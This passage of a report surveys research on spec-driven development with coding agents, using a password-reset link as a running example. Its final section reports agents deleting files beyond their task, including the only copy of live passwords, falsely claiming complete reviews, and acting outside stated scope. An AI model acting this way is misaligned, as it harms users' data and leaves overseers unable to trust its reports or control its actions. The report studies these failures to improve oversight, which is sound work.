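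Regenerating code is riskier once people are using it. Monperrus advises treating anything the spec doesn't describe as intentionally undefined, so each new version may handle it differently. Since the reset spec doesn't mention old links, one version might cancel the old link when the user asks for a new one, and the next might leave it working. A new version might also rename the `sent_at` column and be unable to read the links already in the database.

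Monperrus suggests two ways to find such gaps. One is to check whether the spec describes every tool call and error condition in the generated code, which requires a person or another agent to read the code. The other is to have two engineers or two models implement the spec independently and compare how the results behave. If the owner did this with the reset link and only one version cancelled the old link, she would learn that her spec had a gap without reading any code. She would find only the differences she tested for, though, and two models may well make the same wrong guess.

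### Why people trust compilers

Monperrus, Grove and the O'Reilly article all compare agents to compilers. Apart from a few specialists, programmers stopped inspecting compiler output decades ago, for good reasons.

The most important difference between code and a plain-English specification is that a programming language has a defined meaning. A language standard defines what a valid program does, so anyone can show when a compiler gets it wrong. The reset link's code refuses a link when `now() - link.sent_at > timedelta(minutes=30)`, so it accepts a link exactly 30 minutes after the time in `sent_at` and refuses it any later. "The link expires after 30 minutes" doesn't even specify when the 30 minutes start. If an agent started counting when the user first opened the email, the owner couldn't use that sentence to prove the agent wrong.

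Compilers are also repeatable. The same version, with the same settings and source, normally produces the same program, so earlier test results still apply. Developers of a compiler that can compile itself often have it do so twice and check that the two results match byte for byte. Monperrus's two agents only had to satisfy the same 926-word spec, not produce identical code. An agent can write different code each time it runs, and the provider may change the model. Monperrus recommends fixing the model version and logging every run. That makes a bad result easier to trace, but a small edit to the spec can still change unrelated parts of the code. Repeatability is also not enough by itself, since an agent could misread a sentence the same way every time.

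People have also tested popular compilers on an enormous number of programs, and when one user reports a bug, the fix protects everyone else. Agents come closest to compilers on this point, because so many people use them. But experience with an agent carries over less reliably between projects. If one owner discovers that her agent took "works once" to mean "opens once", she corrects her own spec, but the next team's agent may make the same mistake.

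A programmer who skips the assembly code has usually read or written the source, which determines what the program will do. But an owner who approves three lines about a reset link lets the agent decide the order of the steps and how to handle simultaneous requests. Böckeler wonders whether the next layer above code will be a set of standard program structures, enforced by automatic checks, rather than the natural language many enthusiasts hope for.

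Aviation has formal rules on when developers may skip reviews of generated code. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires developers of critical software to review the source code against its requirements and design. Instead of writing source code by hand, some developers build a model in a precise modelling language, and a code generator turns it into a language such as C. To skip some of the source-code reviews, they must first qualify the generator under a companion standard, DO-330. For the most critical software, this takes about as much care as the aircraft software itself, with written requirements for the generator, reviews of its design and code, and exhaustive testing. The qualification covers a particular version of the generator, used in a particular way. The developers must still review the model and test the finished program.

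Ordinary compilers usually don't go through qualification. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, allows this because developers test the compiled program against its requirements. For the most critical software, they must also examine any machine code that they can't trace back to the source. So even a compiler with a good reputation must have its output checked in aviation, which has some of the strictest software rules.

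An agent that reads English prose could not qualify. Someone would first have to define the correct output for every spec the agent might receive, which English doesn't allow, and would then have to repeat the work for each new model. An EARS sentence leaves less room for interpretation than "the link works once", and an acceptance test has a defined meaning because a computer runs it. This precision makes a wrong result easier to recognise, but it doesn't make the agent repeatable. The team would therefore have to follow the rule for unqualified tools, which allows almost any tool if the team verifies what it produces. For a coding agent, that means reading the code or having tests good enough to replace the reading.

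## Do people read specifications and plans closely enough to judge them?

Approving a spec is useful only if the reviewer has read it and would have noticed a mistake in it. Several research teams have recently asked people who work with coding agents what they read before they approve, but the best experiments on whether careful readers notice mistakes are older or come from outside programming.

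### How much of a spec people read

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google interviewed 21 practitioners of spec-driven development between May and September 2026. They also analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments about it and examined 36,890 spec files from 266 active and popular GitHub repositories. Eight of the interviewees had built and released a tool for spec-driven development, and the researchers call the other 13 tool users.

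Nearly all the interviewees had an agent draft the spec and then reviewed the draft in some way. The table shows how many used each method of review.

| | Tool users | Tool makers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole spec | 3 | 4 |
| Skimmed it or read parts | 6 | 1 |
| Left the review mainly to other agents | 4 | 1 |
| Not classified | 0 | 2 |

Only three of the 13 tool users read their specs in full. The tool makers and users who did so typically worked in organisations where several colleagues reviewed each spec. In one team a technical lead had to approve it, and in another several people reviewed it in sections. The researchers therefore suspect that the workplace matters as much as the person's role. That seems plausible, since someone who expects a colleague to ask about a requirement has a reason to read it first.

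The people who left the review to agents had other models criticize the draft or list its gaps. A second model could well flag that the reset spec leaves out old links, but only the owner can say what should happen to them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a person who leaves this reading to agents gives up the one point where a human decides what the system should do.

Skimming is easier to defend. One tool maker argued that the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria express what the person wants, while much of the rest is there for the agent. A reader who concentrates on those parts may catch most of the mistakes she would find by reading the whole spec. But the parts she skips can also contain a misreading of intent. For example, the acceptance criteria might require the link to work once, while a paragraph about the database has the site mark a link as used when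 the page loads. The criteria look fine, but the mail scanner still breaks the feature by opening the link first.

Even partial reading helped some people find out what they wanted. Five interviewees noticed gaps in their own thinking when they saw the agent's draft, though only one of them read specs in full. Eighteen of the 21 interviewees, including all seven who skimmed, also found that specs made agents more reliable. Close reading may therefore matter less than expected, or people may be poor judges of what helps them. The interviewees also could not separate the effect of specs from that of better models. One team on Reddit found that working from specs took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, but could not prove that the code was better.

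The interviews give some support to concentrating on acceptance criteria. Of the eleven interviewees who set or checked those criteria themselves, or defined the tests, two described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The researchers did not count defects, so the eleven may have been more confident without being more correct.

### Traces of review in public projects

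The repositories contain little evidence that anyone besides the author read the specs. Most spec files (98.3%) had a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person had ever edited a spec. The researchers found 1,731 GitHub review comments attached to particular lines of specs, but bots wrote 68.5% of them. Most of the human comments were replies in discussions that another person or a bot had started. People started a discussion about a line of a spec only 112 times, in 31 of the 266 repositories.

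The authorship figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers' records do not track files across moves, so they can omit earlier authors when OpenSpec moves a finished change to its archive. Archived changes make up more than half the files in the sample.

A spec with one author may still have had several readers, because someone who reads it and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and a team may discuss it in a meeting or a chat. Public projects may also differ from companies, where a product manager or a senior engineer is more likely to look at a spec. The repositories therefore probably show less review than takes place. The interviews may well overstate it, because people who volunteer to talk about specs for an hour are likely to take them more seriously than most. Three of 13 users reading specs in full seems low for such a group.

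### Why people skim

Length alone doesn't explain the skimming. The median OpenSpec file for a change in progress has 334 words, and the median Spec Kit spec has 1,286, which takes five or six minutes to read. Some private documents are much longer, such as the thousand-line plans at HumanLayer. Interviewees also complained that long specs written by agents are hard to read. The spec comes with a plan and a task list, and the next change adds another set.

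Another possible reason is that specs contain a lot that their approvers don't need. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to assess 1,000 of the documents, and from the results they estimate that 77.6% of specs contain implementation detail, meaning instructions on how to build the software. In 58.2% the detail fills a section or more. Three quarters of the specs with such detail name particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. The guidance in both OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to put this material in the design or plan instead of the spec.

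Most tool users included it anyway, often for good reasons. They added detail where they didn't trust the agent to work something out, or where it could not know about an internal system. This helps the agent but makes the document harder for people to review. If the line about the 30-minute limit sits between two paragraphs on database columns, an owner who isn't a programmer has to find the one sentence she can judge. The researchers did not test whether people skim mixed documents more, but they recommend that tools first show the sections on what to build, which would be easy to try.

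### Taking the plan for the work

Programmers can read the technical parts, but some infer too much from a good plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly used coding agents at work. The developers set limits in advance, worked out a plan with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. Few paid much attention while the agent was working, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

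The developers discussed the last stage most and found it hard, because they knew the agent's code less well than their own, there was a lot of it, and they had to reread it after each correction. The researchers identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope. The one that matters most for upstream review is treating the plan as a faithful picture of what the agent did. Five participants did this, judging the result by how good the plan seemed, which was easier than reading all the code. One of them, who did not care what the agent did in between, said "I just look at the plan." Another had adopted spec-driven development because watching and criticising every step took too long.

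This shortcut combines two beliefs, that the design is sound and that the agent implemented it correctly, but reading the plan gives evidence only for the first. In Skarich's experiment, some repairs failed despite a correct plan when the model had also read a wrong explanation of the bug. A developer could have correctly approved those plans and still received broken code.

The other shortcuts were to accept passing tests as proof of correctness, to skim summaries and file lists for anything odd, and to trust the agent on subjects the developer did not know well. That last shortcut is as much a problem for plans as for code. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another admitted having to trust the model on libraries they had never used. Both developers could read what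 the agent wrote but had little basis for objecting to it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can check, not as laziness. The shortcuts are reasonable for a prototype that nobody will depend on. One participant, whose colleagues make decisions based on how the code works, instead read and approved every line.

The study can't show how common the habit is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and five people are too few to estimate a rate. The interviews also date from July and August 2025. Agents can now take on much longer tasks, so the result can differ more from the plan, but they may also follow plans better than they did then.

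### Would a careful reader notice?

The results of an experiment with everyday tasks are discouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with a language-model agent on six tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers examined the effects of involving people in the planning, where they could correct the steps, and in the execution.

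People often improved the results by repairing imperfect plans and catching errors during execution. But taking part in planning or execution did not make them better at trusting the agent's correct results and doubting its wrong ones. The researchers think plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks people made the plan worse.

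Most people know what a flight booking should look like, so a convincing but bad plan for a database change might well fool them more easily than a bad plan for a booking. But programmers have practice criticising designs and can run the code afterwards. We can't infer from the result how often developers would approve bad plans, but it suggests that letting people edit a plan is not enough to make them doubt it when they should.

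How people read a specification can affect how well they judge it. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) gave 48 computer science graduate students, in teams of three, two requirements documents with known faults, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. Some students read without a set method, some used a checklist of common faults, and the rest followed scenarios, which are step-by-step procedures for finding one kind of fault. In each team using scenarios, one member looked for inconsistent data, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

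Teams with scenarios found roughly 35% more of the known faults than teams with a checklist or no method. Readers with a scenario were better at finding the faults it covered and no worse at finding others. Using a checklist made no difference compared with having no method. Meeting to pool findings didn't help overall either, because the number of faults that members forgot or neglected to report was about the same as the number they discovered by talking. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* and found the same pattern, although some replications by other researchers found no advantage for scenarios.

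A reader can tick "requirements are complete" on a checklist generated by Spec Kit without checking whether they are. With a scenario for the reset spec, the reader would instead list everything that could happen to a link between being sent and expiring, then find the requirement that covers each event. The list might include a mail scanner opening the link, a user asking for a second one, and two requests arriving at once. The exercise takes perhaps ten minutes and requires no knowledge of the code, but the reader does have to imagine what can happen to an email.

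Dividing the work among three readers is harder to copy, because many people who supervise agents work alone. One person could read the spec three times, looking for a different kind of fault each time, but the experiment did not test that. The students also knew their task was to find faults, whereas an owner waiting for the agent to start coding mainly wants to approve the spec.

### Do better specs go with better software?

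If people judged specs well and corrected them, projects with better specs should have fewer problems. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests for this link in 114 open-source repositories. The researchers scored each repository's specs, plans and task lists from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, such as whether each requirement has one clear meaning and can be checked. Seven of the ten come from an international standard for requirements. The researchers then divided the repositories into three groups by total score.

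| Median for each group | Lowest scores | Middle | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

The first row shows that the projects with the best specs devoted a much smaller share of their commits (saved sets of changes) to fixing bugs. But the code itself did not clearly contain fewer bugs. The researchers counted bugs with SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, and the difference between the top and bottom groups was small enough to be chance. Across all the scores, better specs were weakly associated with fewer bugs. The top group also had significantly fewer vulnerabilities than the bottom group, but vulnerabilities showed no significant trend across all the scores. The middle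 group had the most bugs and the most vulnerabilities.

Team size could explain the gap in bug fixes. The projects with the best specs had about four times as many contributors as those with the worst. A larger team is more likely to include someone who insists on clear documents and someone who tests changes before they go in, so having more people could lead to both good specs and few fixes. A larger team may also add more features, which lowers the share of commits that fix bugs even if the number of bugs is the same. The measure also depends on how teams label commits, because it counts only those whose messages begin with a word such as "fix" or "hotfix". The researchers did not control for team size or other differences between projects, and they present the associations as ideas for further testing. Comparing projects with similar numbers of contributors would be a good start.

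The scores also rate only the documents and don't measure how people read them. An agent can write a tidy spec that its owner never opens. One of the 15 practitioners whom Claudino and colleagues interviewed said of records linking each requirement to its code that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". Still, most of the 15 endorsed every one of the 40 writing practices the researchers drew from the better repositories. One practice is to word requirements consistently, and one interviewee's team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

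The scoring shows that people can judge some aspects of a spec reliably. When two of the researchers scored the same repositories separately, they gave identical marks about four times out of five. However, they had a detailed guide and no deadline. They judged whether the documents were clear, complete and consistent, but could not tell whether a requirement was what the project's owner wanted.

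### When approval becomes routine

Developers can also skip careful review even when they know how to do it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about coding agents' requests for permission to act, such as to run a command or read a file. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. For requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, the share was 21%.

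Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap after allowing for how long and how often people had used agents, but the survey can't show what caused it.

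These findings are about requests to run commands, which differ from specs. Such requests are usually short and arrive in the middle of other work, and it is sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without much thought. The findings also depend on people describing their own habits honestly. But half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to small requests.

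The researchers suspect that developers look less closely as requests multiply during a session. This would matter a great deal for approval gates, but it is a hypothesis for future studies. They did not test it, and they measured neither the number of requests nor the attention people paid to each. The closest evidence in the survey is that developers who found handling requests and interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. That finding concerns how demanding people found the requests, not how many they received. Earlier research on computer security warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times.

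A developer who takes ten changes a day through Kiro's standard workflow has 30 documents to confirm. Researchers could test whether the developer reads the last as carefully as the first by planting mistakes in documents throughout the day and counting how many the developer catches.

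## How can an agent misread intent when the specification was approved?

Even if the owner of the password-reset page carefully reads and approves all three lines of her spec, the agent can follow every line and still build something she doesn't want.

### Four routes to the wrong page

A spec can leave something out. Hers doesn't say what happens to an old password-reset link when the user requests another, as users often do when an email is slow to arrive. If the second request cancels the first link, a user who clicks the link in the older email gets an error. If it doesn't, the unused link still works after the user resets the password with the other one, and anyone who finds it could change the password again. The agent has to choose one behaviour, and the owner may not learn which until a user complains.

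A phrase can also have two readings. When the mail queue is busy, the site might create a link at 12:00 and send it at 12:10. "The link expires after 30 minutes" could then mean 12:30 or 12:40. A programmer can tell from the plan's `sent_at` column that the 30 minutes start when the link is sent, but the owner approved only the sentence.

Sometimes the owner doesn't yet know what she wants. She tries an expired link on the finished page, sees only a refusal, and realises that the page needs a button to request a new link. She couldn't have caught the agent's misunderstanding by reading the three lines more carefully, because she had no view on the matter until she tried the link.

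A misreading is hardest to detect when one agent writes the spec, the tests and the code. If the agent takes an emailed link that "works once" to mean one that "opens once", it may put that rule in the spec, write a test to check that a second opening fails, and write code that passes. Every automatic check then succeeds, even though mail scanners break the page by opening the link before the user does.

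Misreadings are common in everyday work with agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 27% of the 16,118 moments they found, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer's request had an important gap, though this figure is rough because the model's labels for causes matched experts' labels in only 72% of a sample.

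Developers in such sessions rarely write a full specification first, so misreadings may be less common when they do. But the study counts only the misreadings that a developer noticed and mentioned. Unnoticed misreadings are a greater concern for a team that has stopped reading code.

### Do agents notice what is missing?

An agent that noticed a gap in the specification could ask the user about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do. A language model shortened 500 GitHub bug reports that people had judged complete, removing details such as error messages. Another model played the user and used the original report to answer the agent's questions.

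Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate at telling shortened reports from complete ones. When the instructions merely allowed questions, it still asked none on 44% of the shortened reports. When the instructions stressed that asking was critical to success, that fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. In a separate test that made questions compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on shortened reports was 89% of its rate on complete ones. It usually explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

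Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness on harder tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half changes to existing software and half database queries. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or two conflicting instructions. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions at any point.

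*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles an owner commissioning software. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then built the software without further help. The table shows how often agents succeeded with different amounts of information.

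| | No questions | Agent could ask | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database queries (Trinh and colleagues) | near 0% | 39% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, existing software (Trinh and colleagues) | near 0% | 9% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Upwork jobs (Li and colleagues) | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, Upwork jobs (Li and colleagues) | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The two experiments are hard to compare. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and they counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Li and colleagues told agents to ask about important details, so their results don't show whether an agent would ask unprompted. The best model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the jobs after asking questions.

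In both experiments, answers helped a lot, but agents stopped asking too soon. When agents on the Upwork jobs chose to start coding, they had typically learned between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements in full, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks. A smaller model solved more tasks after Trinh and colleagues trained it to ask better questions, so the weakness is probably not permanent.

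The experimental results seem to conflict on when an agent should ask questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it could read just the task. Most gaps became visible only when it compared the request with the existing data. An owner who reviews a spec by itself may well have the same difficulty. But on the Upwork jobs, agents did worse when they asked during coding than when they asked before it. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused their old assumptions with the new answers.

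The results are consistent with each other if the agent inspects the existing system, then asks its questions, then starts to write. The agents on the Upwork jobs could inspect the supplied files before asking, and OpenSpec's optional `explore` step puts the work in the same order.

Agents are also better at noticing some kinds of gap than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode established before coding with a checked list of what they needed to know. All three were best at establishing the purpose and scope of a change. Codex covered only about 42% of the points about code structure, and about the same share of those about the meaning of the data. For example, an agent may miss the question of whether a time in the database records when a link was created or when it was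 sent, and an owner who isn't a programmer is unlikely to raise it either.

### Turning intent into a checkable statement

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats the gap between what a person means and what a computer can check as a separate research problem. Intent formalization is the automatic translation of an informal wish into statements that a computer can check. It differs from writing or verifying the program, because the code and the verification can both be flawless even when those statements are wrong.

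Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could reasonably be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appeared twice. A language model will usually pick the first without mentioning the second. A single test with the expected result shows which one is intended. More demanding forms of specification include rules that the program checks each time it runs, and logical statements that a proof tool can check for every possible input. By this standard, a Spec Kit document is still informal, because a computer can't check its sentences against the code.

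The central difficulty is that only the user can confirm that a statement is right. Researchers can partly work around this by using examples that pair an input with its correct output. A statement is sound for a set of examples if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a tool alters the correct outputs to produce wrong ones, and the statement's completeness is the share of these it rejects.

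Expert reviewers gave a "strong" label to a specification for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An automatic check showed it was incomplete, because an empty result always satisfies it. The test of the reset link at 12:31 is incomplete in the same way, because a site that refuses every link passes it.

These measures need correct examples, which have to come from the user. To choose them, TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several versions of the program and looks for an input on which they behave differently. It then shows the user a proposed result for that input and asks whether it is right.

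Different versions of the reset-link code might count the 30 minutes from when the link was created or from when it was sent. A similar tool could ask the owner whether the site should accept a link created at 12:00, sent at 12:10 and used at 12:35. Versions that count from creation would refuse it because 35 minutes have passed, and the others would accept it because only 25 have. She could answer without knowing anything about the database, and her answer would become an acceptance test.

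Like Monperrus's comparison of independent implementations, the method can't reveal a mistake that every version shares. Lahiri also acknowledges that generating enough versions becomes expensive for large changes, and that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions. The reset link, by contrast, depends on a database, a mail queue and other companies' email software.

### When the tests repeat the mistake

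*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. The researchers had five language models write short programs and kept some of those that gave wrong answers. Each model then wrote tests both by continuing a conversation that already contained the faulty code and by starting a new one with only the task description.

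The tests from the continued conversation caught about 14% of the faults, and the fresh tests caught about 25%. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran did not explain the difference. The researchers suspect the expected results in the tests caused it. In a related comparison, adding the task description to the code barely helped, which suggests that a model largely stops relying on the description when it can see the code.

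Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out the easiest faults and tested fairly small or old models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. But *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an agent that repeatedly revises its tests and code together. In most of the agent's failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed tests the agent had not seen.

Stronger models may avoid misreading intent when the spec is precise. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) argue that an agent's tests can confirm its own misunderstanding, but they did not observe this when Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services five times each. All 15 programs were correct, though the tests were incomplete.

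Jain's rule that tests must come from the spec and be written before the code is a sensible response to Konstantinou and colleagues' result, but it does not address mistakes already in the spec.

### Is this the waterfall again?

A team can respond to these gaps by writing a more detailed spec, but critics regard this as a step backwards. In *Spec-Driven Development*, Zaninotto (2025) compares the method to the waterfall process, in which a team specifies everything before it builds anything. He mentions a developer who used Spec Kit to add the current date to a time-tracking app's display and got eight files with 1,300 lines of text.

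His deeper objection is that a long plan accumulates guesses, and more planning can't show which are wrong. He prefers to pick the riskiest assumption, build the simplest experiment that tests it, and continue from the result. He made a 3D sculpting tool this way in about ten hours, without a spec. His instructions were often short and vague, and he corrected the program whenever the agent misunderstood him or his own idea turned out badly.

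Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who has written for Kiro's blog, rejects the comparison with waterfall in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (2026). According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), the two differ because teams still work in rounds but revise the spec before the code. The tools allow this, but it only partly answers the comparison, because the owner needs to see something running to find out what to revise.

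Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, answers the objection better in *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*. When he starts a new application, he would rather spend ten minutes on a poor spec, have an agent build a prototype in 20 minutes, and revise the spec after seeing what the agent assumed. The first versions of many of his apps had confusing screens, and he thinks he could not have foreseen this however long he worked on the initial spec. He has the agent fix the problem and add the decision to the spec, so that later versions have to follow it.

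Ng recommends this for early work that a team can throw away. For a large system, he would still choose the database and decide how to divide the system into services in advance, because these decisions are hard to change. The reset link falls in between. The owner can safely try it on a test copy of the site, but a mistake on the live site would lock out real users.

Ng's and Zaninotto's approaches are more alike than the argument about waterfall suggests. Both let the agent build early, and they judge the result by using it. Zaninotto says he never looked at the code of some fairly complex programs he built this way. The main difference is that Ng writes his corrections into the spec. A team that doesn't read code has good reason to do the same, since otherwise its decisions are recorded only in old chat logs.

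### Choosing a remedy

The remedies catch different mistakes, and the evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

| Remedy | A reset-link mistake it could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | The spec leaves out what happens to the first link | Several experiments with simulated users |
| Concrete examples | The 30 minutes start at the wrong moment | A small study with developers |
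| Stated non-goals | The agent redesigns the login page as well | Practitioners' advice |
| A second agent that reads the spec afresh | Opening the link counts as using it | One experiment on three small services |
| A prototype before approval | An expired link leads to a dead end | First-hand accounts |

Clarifying questions have the most evidence behind them, but that evidence somewhat overstates their value because the simulated users knew every answer, replied at once and never tired of being asked. A real owner may not know whether a second request should cancel the first link. Better methods of choosing questions may help. *CONTRA* (2026) presents one that collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. On a set of ambiguous programming problems, this method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

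There is less evidence for concrete examples, but it comes from real people. In a controlled study that Lahiri describes, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also found the work less demanding with TiCoder. The tasks were small programming problems, so we don't know how well the method works for a feature with 65 acceptance criteria. Examples are still worth trying, since the owner could add two or three example times of day to her spec in a minute.

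Non-goals state what a change must not touch, such as the login page. GitHub advises including them, and an O'Reilly article on how much to specify recommends them even for small tasks, but offers no measurements. They are meant to stop agents from going beyond what the developer asked for, which happened in 10% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found. An agent may ignore non-goals, and they only help with additions that the owner can foresee.

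The same article suggests giving the draft spec to a second agent and telling it to look for ways to meet the written criteria while violating the intent. Sion and April tested something similar. Agents that had not seen the code wrote tests from the spec, and in 91% of runs they reported at least one open question. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one spec, including whether "case-insensitive" applies beyond the basic Latin alphabet. A fresh copy of the builder's model raised that point in seven of ten runs, but never when it saw the code from the start. No agent asked whether an administrator may read other people's documents, a question an owner would probably consider more important.

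It is unclear whether the second agent should be a different model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that particular models tend to repeat the same faulty reasoning across their solutions, which is a reason to use a different one. In Sion and April's experiment, however, GPT-5.5 caught fewer planted faults than Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model that had written the code, did in a fresh conversation. They tried only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task. So far, the evidence is stronger for using a fresh conversation than for using a different provider.

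Prototyping has the weakest formal evidence of the remedies that seem clearly worth using. Ng and Zaninotto describe their own projects, and neither measured how many mistakes a prototype revealed. But a prototype is the only one of the five remedies that lets the owner react to a working version of the feature, and an agent can build one for a small feature in a few minutes. She would discover that an expired link leads to a dead end the first time she clicked one, though she could still miss the mail-scanner problem.

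## Does the agent build what was approved?

Even if the owner's spec for the reset link is complete and describes exactly what she intended, approving it does little good unless the agent follows it. Some developers assume the agent will, and judge the finished work by how good the plan was.

### Drift, extra work and false reports

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of implementation drift, a departure from the approved spec or plan. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash was asked to add a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. It chose a design that would preserve a particular error, although nobody had asked it to, and its code failed two of the 69 tests. Asking the agent whether it had met the requirement might not have revealed the problem, because the design did meet it under the agent's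 own assumptions.

An agent may also do more than it was asked. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. It deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed.

An agent may report work it didn't do, such as claiming to have reviewed every file in a project when it never opened some of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had read. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line of it, yet in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs the agent left at least one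 requested file unread. The reports from 80.4% of those incomplete runs were misleading. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

These were review tasks, so the rates may not apply to building a feature. But an agent that checks finished code against the documents in Spec Kit or OpenSpec does much the same job. It may report no gaps without having opened the file that sets the limit to 60 minutes. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found unsupported claims of completion in building work too, along with programs that look complete but have little working functionality when run.

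### Do written limits work?

Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the request included a block stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 acted outside the scope in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. Two other models showed a similar gap. One of them, Sonnet 4.6, acted outside the scope in 3.9% of runs with the block and 15.8% without it.

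The researchers saw this as a problem for testing, because an agent that reads the limits in its prompt no longer has to work them out. But it helps people writing specs, and gives some support to the advice to write down non-goals. The benefit is probably smaller in everyday use, because the 76 tasks were hand-picked. When the researchers varied the wording and the files across 500 tasks, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The owner also has to foresee what needs protecting, and remembering every file an agent must not delete is harder than listing the ones it may.

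*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, recorded out-of-scope actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. Its method searches for situations where agents are likely to overreach, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

Agents do worse when there are many instructions to follow. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 358 programming tasks with conditions a senior engineer might add, such as changing files in only one folder, reproducing a bug before fixing it, or listing the commands used. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the coding tool Cline, met 70.1% of the individual conditions but met every checked condition on only 19.0% of tasks.

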